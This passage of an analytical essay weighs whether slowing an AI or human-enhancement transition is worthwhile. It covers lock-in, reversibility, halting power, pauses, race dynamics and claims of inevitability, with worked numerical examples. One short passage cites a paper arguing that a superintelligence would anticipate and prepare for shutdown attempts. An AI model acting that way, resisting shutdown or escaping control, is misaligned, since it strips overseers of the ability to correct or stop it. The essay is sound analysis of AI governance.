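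Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. Jedlička expects major conflict before or during the spread of AI, set off partly by what people expect to happen.

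Opposition would be much more likely to succeed if it came early. A strike can hurt a company that needs its workers, but it has no effect once machines have replaced them. Slow change gives people more years to organise, but they lose bargaining power during those years as machines take over their work. The comparison with oil states gives some reason for hope, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its taxpayers, if people build those institutions first. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and police.

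### When brief entrenchment becomes lasting

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a temporary hold on power could lead to it. Leaders of a world government who are confident of keeping power for 10 years may use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

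Suppose the leaders have a 20 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that this chance halves in each later one. They then have about a 65 per cent chance of keeping power for ever. More than half of their total risk of losing it comes in the first ten years, when their rule still looks temporary. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent in every period, fewer than a third of such governments would last through the first five periods, 310 years in total, and all of them would fall eventually.

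No government has lasted forever, but MacAskill argues that this doesn't show none ever will, because a roulette ball also keeps moving until it settles, and the forces that used to unsettle rulers may disappear. Rulers have always died, but future ones might not age, or might copy their minds. They could train AI systems to enforce a constitution, and keep copies of the original systems to check that later versions had not changed. They could also design loyal subjects, and people might edit their own beliefs so that no argument could change them.

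Other changes could remove threats from outside. A single world power would have no rivals, and a society that had already invented everything would face no disruptive inventions. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them. The point of no return might come well before any of these changes happened, if a government had already secured enough time to bring them about.

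### What slow change makes easier

A slow change leaves more people unchanged at any given time and allows more time for harms to appear before it is complete. The table shows how much this helps when an enhancement spreads at a steady rate until everyone has it. In the middle column, a harm becomes visible ten years after the first people adopt the enhancement. In the last column, it becomes visible only when 60 per cent have adopted it, as might happen with a harm to society as a whole. In both cases, stopping the spread takes another five years.

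| Time until everyone has it | Share changed if harm shows after 10 years | Share changed if harm shows at 60% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 75% | 85% |
| 40 years | 38% | 73% |
| 60 years | 25% | 68% |

If the harm takes a fixed time to appear, spreading the change over 60 years instead of 20 leaves three-quarters of people unchanged instead of one-quarter. If the harm depends on how many people have adopted the enhancement, slowing down helps much less, because it only reduces the number of people who adopt it during the five years it takes to stop.

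Speed can also determine whether a change is reversible at all. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) distinguishes systems that tip when conditions pass a critical level, as in the farming valley, from those that tip when conditions change faster than a critical rate. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), an ecosystem may survive a slow change largely intact but shift to a different state if the change is fast enough. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) explains that the system in such cases fails to keep up with its moving point of balance and may never return.

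Regulators trying to keep up with a technology could be in a similar position. Suppose the technology advances by the same amount each year until it has moved 100 units, and the regulators close a fifth of the previous year's gap each year. If the gap exceeds 20 units, they lose control permanently. They can keep up with an advance of 4 units a year, which completes the change in 25 years. At 5 units a year, the change would take 20 years, but they lose control in the eighth. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured a critical rate for human institutions, but a defender of slowness who could measure one would have a much stronger case.

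### Reversibility in place of slowness

In the base example, going now is worth 22 if nobody can undo a bad transition. If people can undo it with probability r, at no cost and before it does its damage, they avoid an expected loss of 48r, so going now is worth

22 + 48r.

Waiting for full information is worth 60, so going now is better if r is above 38 ÷ 48, or about 0.79. People who could make a bad transition that easy to undo would not need to wait.

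If the report were right only 80 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 38.4, and going now would be better if r exceeded about 0.34. If the report were always right but undoing the transition reduced the payoff by 20, r would have to exceed 0.95. If people would heed a warning only with probability s, waiting is worth 12 + 48s. It is then better than going now only if s exceeds r by more than about 0.21, which means people would have to be considerably more likely to refuse a bad transition than to undo one.

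Making the transition reversible also takes resources. If r is 0.9, going now is worth about 65, so people could use resources worth up to 5 for this and still do better than by waiting.

One way to raise r is to keep part of humanity unchanged. If 400 million people, about 5 per cent of the world's population, stayed as they were, humankind would survive in its present form and somebody would still want to go back. But growing at 1 per cent a year, they would take about 300 years to reach 8 billion. They would also need land and enough power to keep it. The foragers who lived beside early farmers were such a population, and most lost their territory. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

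Archives of genomes, manuals and recordings are much cheaper, but they protect only against the loss of information, which is one of the four obstacles to reversal. They don't keep anyone in practice or give anyone a reason to return. An archive can even make a change harder to reverse. For example, a regime could use stored copies of its AI systems to keep later versions loyal.

Regular practice does more to preserve skills. In a simulation by Park and colleagues with highly capable AI, human skill settles at about 16 per cent of its maximum. It settles at about 31 per cent if people work without AI one day in five, and at 53 per cent if they do so two days in five. Working without AI one day in five preserves 92 per cent more skill, but people still lose more than two-thirds of their maximum. For critical work, it might be better to keep a small group fully trained, with a backup system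 and a procedure for switching to it that the staff have rehearsed.

Planned stops give people a chance to study the results and find out whether they can still stop. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests that the country leading in AI could begin with a one-month pause, then extend it if its leaders saw good reason. A short pause is easier to agree on than a long one, and the leaders would know more each time they had to decide. One reader replied that opponents would see the first month as the start of an endless ban. Another pointed out that temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could amount to gradual lock-in.

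Reviews can also become a formality. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution lets people object, appears to consider their objections, and uses this appearance of fairness to hand over more decisions. A planned stop has the same weakness as a law that expires, because people who depended on the machines would vote to carry on.

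### Two transitions that differ only in speed

Imagine two worlds in which people merge with machines and end up in the same condition. The change takes 20 years in one and 200 in the other. At each stage, people in both worlds know the same amount about the results, are equally able to stop or go back, and would lose as much by doing so. Is there any reason to prefer the slower world?

If people could certainly undo a bad transition without loss, option value would give them no reason to slow down. In the base example, going now would then be worth 70 and waiting would be worth 60. People in the slower world would wait longer for any benefits and get no extra protection. In practice, they would probably know more at each stage, having had longer to learn. But knowing more before taking a step helps only if people could not reverse that step, or if it would hurt someone before they did.

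Someone who still prefers the slower world can test her reasons by imagining that people could stop the change at any time in the 20-year world but never in the 200-year world. If she now prefers the faster world, she cared about speed mainly because she expected slow change to be easier to control.

Other reasons for slowness would pass the test, such as people's need for time to adjust. In an occupation where careers last 40 years and workers of every age are equally common, half would retire during a 20-year change and the other half would lose their jobs. Over 200 years, the occupation could disappear through retirement alone. This is a good reason to prefer the slower world, though generous pensions and retraining would meet much of the need with less sacrifice than 180 years of delay.

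If she also wants there to be more human lives of the present kind, she has reason to prefer a change that takes 2,000 years to one that takes 200, and to prefer no change to either. Her wish is therefore a reason to refuse the change rather than to slow it.

Or she might value continuity between generations. In the faster world, a mother could find her grown daughter's mind almost impossible to understand. In the slower one, the change would take about eight generations, and each could still understand its parents and children. She could reasonably want this whether or not anyone could reverse the change. But continuity would make it hard to keep the two worlds equally correctable, because if no generation saw a sharp break with its parents, none would have an obvious occasion to ask whether the change should go on.

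## When the transition cannot be stopped or undone

If the transition can't be undone, people may be in one of three situations. They may be able to halt it now but not reverse it later, unable to halt or reverse it but still able to influence what form it takes, or unable to change anything about it. Those who object to slowing down because waiting would achieve nothing if the transition can't be undone are treating these situations as the same.

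Suppose a government plans a dam that would flood a village. Voters can cancel the project until the water rises, but nobody could restore the village afterwards. If the dam is certain to be built, the villagers can still choose where to build their new houses. If they can't change anything, including the date of the flood, they have no decision to make.

To compare the three situations, we can add a second form of transition to the base example, so that people might face either merger with machines or succession by AI, for instance. Each form has a 60 per cent chance of being good, independently of the other, and people who wait will learn whether each one is good.

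| What people can still do | Value of waiting with full information | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the transition or choose its form | 84 | 72 |
| Choose its form only | 64.8 | 52.8 |
| Nothing | 12 | 0 |

The chance that both forms are bad is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. People who can halt the transition will refuse it in that case and choose a good form otherwise, so waiting is worth 84. People who can't halt it must accept a bad form in that case, which lowers the value by 0.16 × 120, or 19.2, to 64.8. People who can change nothing get 12 whatever they learn.

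Option value is greatest when people can halt the transition, because they can then refuse it as well as choose among its forms. When they can't halt it, the option value depends on how different the available forms are. If merger and succession always turned out alike, perhaps because both relied on the same flawed AI systems, learning the truth wouldn't help anyone choose between them, and the quasi-option value would fall from 52.8 to 0.

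### How much halting power is enough

With only one form of transition, the value of waiting depends on halting power, the probability that a decision to stop would succeed. Call this h. Fully informed people who discover that the transition is bad avoid the loss of 120 only if the halt works, so waiting is worth

12 + 48h.

Going now is worth 22, so waiting is better if h, the probability that a halt would work, exceeds 10 ÷ 48, or about 0.21. Waiting is therefore better even if a halt would fail three times in four.

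But people must also be willing to order the halt. If they would heed a warning with probability s, waiting is worth 12 + 48hs. When h and s are both 0.45, waiting is worth slightly less than going now, although neither probability looks very low. Less reliable information also raises the value of h needed to justify waiting. If people would always heed the report but it was right only 80 per cent of the time, h would have to exceed about 0.38.

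These thresholds also apply to someone who suspects it is already too late. Suppose she is 70 per cent sure that nobody can stop the transition now, and thinks that if someone can, a halt would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Her estimate of h is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so she should still prefer to wait. If she were 90 per cent sure, h would be only 0.08, and the option to halt would no longer justify the delay.

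### When nobody can see the point of no return

Slowness has this kind of option value only before the point of no return, because people cannot use evidence that arrives later to stop a bad transition. After that point, they can still use extra time to influence the form of the change.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the view that people could still intervene after superintelligence exists, such as by shutting it down or denying it access to weapons. The paper argues that a superintelligence would anticipate a shutdown attempt and prepare for it. If so, the point of no return comes before anyone can observe the system they would most like to study.

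Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He envisages a halt that would ban the largest training runs, with inspectors monitoring the data centres that hold the chips. Such a halt is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips and a few large data centres hold most of the computing power.

He lists 15 developments that would make a halt harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He thinks governments could reduce the political influence of AI companies but would find it difficult to reverse society's dependence on AI. It would be almost impossible to reverse progress in training methods or to take back a dangerous model. Nobody knows how to verify that a model's owners have deleted every copy, and a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

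Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Peter Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, and inspectors could miss a cluster of that size.

Nobody knows how many AI chips can be scattered before a halt becomes impossible, or what a system will be able to do until someone has trained it. Peter Barnett therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. This advice is hard to use as it stands, because it would apply equally in every year. To decide how much to give up by acting early, governments need at least a rough estimate of how fast they are losing the power to halt.

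If governments have a 10 per cent chance each year of losing the power to halt the transition, the chance that they still have it after ten years is about 35 per cent. In the base example, waiting ten years for information is then worth about 28.7, and waiting more than 15 years is not worthwhile. If governments could halve the yearly chance of loss to 5 per cent, a ten-year wait would be worth about 40.7, so they would gain about 12 from protecting the power to halt, even if they never used it.

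The measures he recommends, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, are preparations of this kind. They don't stop anyone from developing AI today, and he expects them to cost relatively little. A slowdown helps preserve the power to halt AI development only if it slows whatever is destroying that power. A country that delayed the use of AI in its hospitals while researchers everywhere kept publishing better training methods would give up benefits and still lose the power to halt just as quickly.

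### Using time to make the transition safer

If h is zero, nobody can refuse a bad transition, but people may still be able to make one less likely. Let p be the probability of a bad transition after the wait. Waiting is then worth

100 − 220p.

Waiting is worth more than 22 when p is below about 35.5 per cent. The original risk is 40 per cent, so people must lower it by slightly more than 4.5 percentage points to make up for the delay. If they cut the risk to 30 per cent, waiting is worth 34.

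People may also face danger while they wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when the benefit of spending time on safety outweighs that danger. In Gan's model, an AI lab advances from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. A regulator can slow or pause this advance but never cancels it, and sets the rules before knowing how productive safety research will be. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

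Some of the risk comes from keeping a system in use, and it grows every month. The rest comes from each step to a more capable system, regardless of how long the step takes. A lab that moves more slowly therefore adds to the first risk without reducing the second, unless it uses the extra time to learn how to make later systems safer.

Gan adds the monthly risks together into a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If the lab resumes its original path after a short pause, the pause reduces the total risk when

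m × A > w.

Here m is the proportion of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from pausing for a month. At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, m is about 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002. A month's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117, and it would be worthwhile even if research removed only 0.2 per cent of the later hazard. By month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research no longer lowers the cumulative hazard, because the current system is already dangerous and little of the hazard is still ahead.

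In Gan's calculation, a year's pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, would cut the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, and chose m so that a simpler year-long pause would match the group's guess that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 per cent. The result follows from those judgments and isn't evidence that safety research is that productive.

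If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns increase the risk. A rule that cut the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring researchers to use older AI models would raise it by 16.8 percentage points, because most of the extra time would come late, when the systems are most dangerous. An early pause would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab's supply of chips would keep growing during the pause and the lab would then pass through the dangerous stages faster.

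The best time to pause also depends on how much more productive safety research becomes and how quickly its findings go out of date. If the productivity of safety research triples as systems improve, and half of what researchers learn at the start is out of date by the end, the best year-long pause starts in month 9. This somewhat supports Bostrom's advice to pause late, though starting then lowers the risk only about three points more than pausing immediately.

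A regulator might want to promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. In Gan's scenario, nobody can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, a lab could meet them by doing only safety research for a year and then following its original path with a smaller share of its larger supply of chips. The risk would be 8 per cent, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. So anyone who argues for slowing a transition that cannot be halted needs evidence about how quickly safety research works.

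### The case that the transition is inevitable

The most confident opponents of slowing the transition argue that no decision could prevent it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

Part of their evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as they are possible. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that developed separately also arrived at similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, tax officials and a standing army.

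The other part of the argument is that competition makes a technology hard to stop. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years. Matthew Barnett and colleagues argue that people can forgo a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. A country that refused advanced AI would soon fall far behind.

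Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one scientist's refusal achieves little. It is weaker evidence that joint restraint would achieve little, because nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult. Kulveit objects that the argument ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can also influence which technologies come first.

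The essay argues that people can't refuse automation permanently, but it leaves them some control over when automation arrives. Matthew Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible, and they urge readers to hasten automation, which their own company sells. If people can hasten it, they can presumably also delay it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training computers by reward, gives a more general argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that:

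1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable, and he welcomes it. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends courage and pride.

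None of the four steps in Sutton's argument includes a date, so someone could accept them all and still favour waiting a century. The first step is true, but rivals can make agreements without a world government. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Sutton's conclusion also covers very different futures, since both a world of augmented humans and a world without humans would count as succession. He accepts that the results could be good or bad.

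He adds that change should be voluntary. But if people are really free to refuse a change, it isn't inevitable for them. Perhaps he means that some people will go ahead whatever others do, which is plausible.

### Technologies that people have held back

Human cloning is the best-known case of a technology that did not arrive when predicted. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, describes how the magazine *WIRED* kept treating human cloning as certain. It announced on its February 2001 cover that somebody would clone a human within twelve months.

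There is still no confirmed human clone. Karpf explains that a rogue genius could not have made one alone. Dolly took 277 attempts, and a human clone would have needed a team willing to lie to their university and risk their careers. No binding global treaty was necessary to prevent it. The United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in 2005, by 84 votes to 34, but the declaration had no legal force.

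The restraint on cloning has lasted thirty years, which is some evidence against a high yearly chance of failure. If that chance were 10 per cent, the restraint would have lasted this long only about 4 per cent of the time. If it were 2 per cent, the restraint would have lasted this long about 55 per cent of the time, but would still probably fail within a century. The record is therefore compatible with eventual failure. Restraint that lasts for decades still gives people time to learn, although a halt that later fails may only postpone a bad transition.

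Matthew Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample, but point out that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage. This seriously weakens the comparison with AI. Withholding public money also did much to hold back cloning, whereas private investors are paying for AI. And a single uncontrolled superintelligence might end everyone else's ability to refrain, which a single cloned baby would not have done.

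They prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons, which offer an unmatched military advantage. Only nine countries have these weapons, and South Africa dismantled its own, so restraint has worked better than the comparison might suggest. But restraint has not kept the weapons from the most powerful states, and one builder could be enough to cause succession.

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls superintelligence "far from inevitable" and points to limits people have set on weapons and on the bioengineering of humans. He also concedes that armies chose not to use cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. Others have seldom stopped major powers from developing a technology they badly wanted. On this evidence, whether AI can be halted depends mainly on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come to fear it themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature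 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

In other cases, some people had strong incentives to go ahead but refrained or hesitated. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies of such cases in nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

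For transformation, heritable gene editing is a closer comparison than any of these, because it is one way to change humanity. The restraint on it held after He Jiankui announced the births of gene-edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but it is now under pressure again. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics, a start-up in New York, wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, the restraint could weaken without anyone breaking the law, because people might decide they no longer want it. That would be a failure of restraint, but it might also be an example of learning by waiting.

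### How belief in inevitability weakens the power to halt

Mistaken beliefs about what is possible can affect what happens. According to a survey of technological restraint on the legal website Verfassungsblog, people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Conversely, believing that nobody can stop a technology may help it spread.

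*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the "Trust" case, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing while the other races. In the "Preemption" case, each state fears the other's lead more than catastrophe, and racing is the only stable outcome.

In the first case, whether a country should pause depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose, for illustration, that each country values a joint pause at 10, a joint race at 4, racing while the other pauses at 8, and pausing while the other races at 0. Each should then pause only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

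If each country thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will pause, both pause. If commentators persuade them that the race is unstoppable and they lower their estimates to 60 per cent, both race, and the commentators appear to have been right. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each country would do better to race however confident it was that the other would pause.

We can't dismiss every claim of inevitability as self-fulfilling. Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption is most likely when the two states are almost level. A pause becomes stable as governments come to fear losing control more than they value winning. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing, because experts and the public have become more worried.

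Some legislators seem to hold these beliefs. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. An executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

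Leach argues that this belief led senators to treat a pause as infeasible. Transcripts can show that industry and senators spoke alike, but not that one persuaded the other. Blumenthal may also have been making a correct forecast about his colleagues, but as chairman of the subcommittee he could help change the outcome he was predicting by working to make a pause happen.

In the base example, each drop of 0.1 in h lowers the value of waiting by 4.8. If h were really 0.3 but everyone believed it was 0.1, they would go ahead now even though waiting would be better. People who overestimated their power to halt might instead spend years gathering information they couldn't use, when safety work would have helped them more.

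### Reasons for slowness that need no power to halt

Some reasons for going slowly hold even if h is zero. We can test whether a reason depends on option value by asking whether it would still hold if people had to fix all their plans today and ignore anything they learned later. Option value would disappear in that case, because it comes from being able to change the plan.

People would still have some chance to shape the outcome. Forethought distinguishes keeping options open from steering society towards a better path, for example by working out what values and rights AI systems should have. If people later use what they learn to choose between forms of transition, they gain the limited kind of option value shown in the earlier table. But if they already know they need better safety methods or stronger courts, and only lack the time to develop them, the benefit of having more time doesn't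 depend on whether they later change their minds.

People could also use the time to reduce the harm that a bad transition would do. They might protect land for people who stay unchanged, or make sure that those who lose their jobs still have an income. These measures are worth having even if nobody expects a better forecast of how the transition will go. Suppose, in the base example, that people cannot halt the transition once it starts and that the odds stay the same. Waiting is then better than going now if preparations reduce the harm from 120 to less than 95.

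Finally, delay might give people now alive more time. If a transition were certain to kill everyone, putting it off for 30 years would let most people live decades longer, and many would die of old age before it happened. They would gain this time even if they learned nothing and the transition were just as bad when it came.

This last reason can also favour speed, because a good transition might save people who would otherwise die during the delay. As in Bostrom's calculations, whether it favours speed or delay depends on how likely the transition is to kill people and how much longer they would live if it went well.
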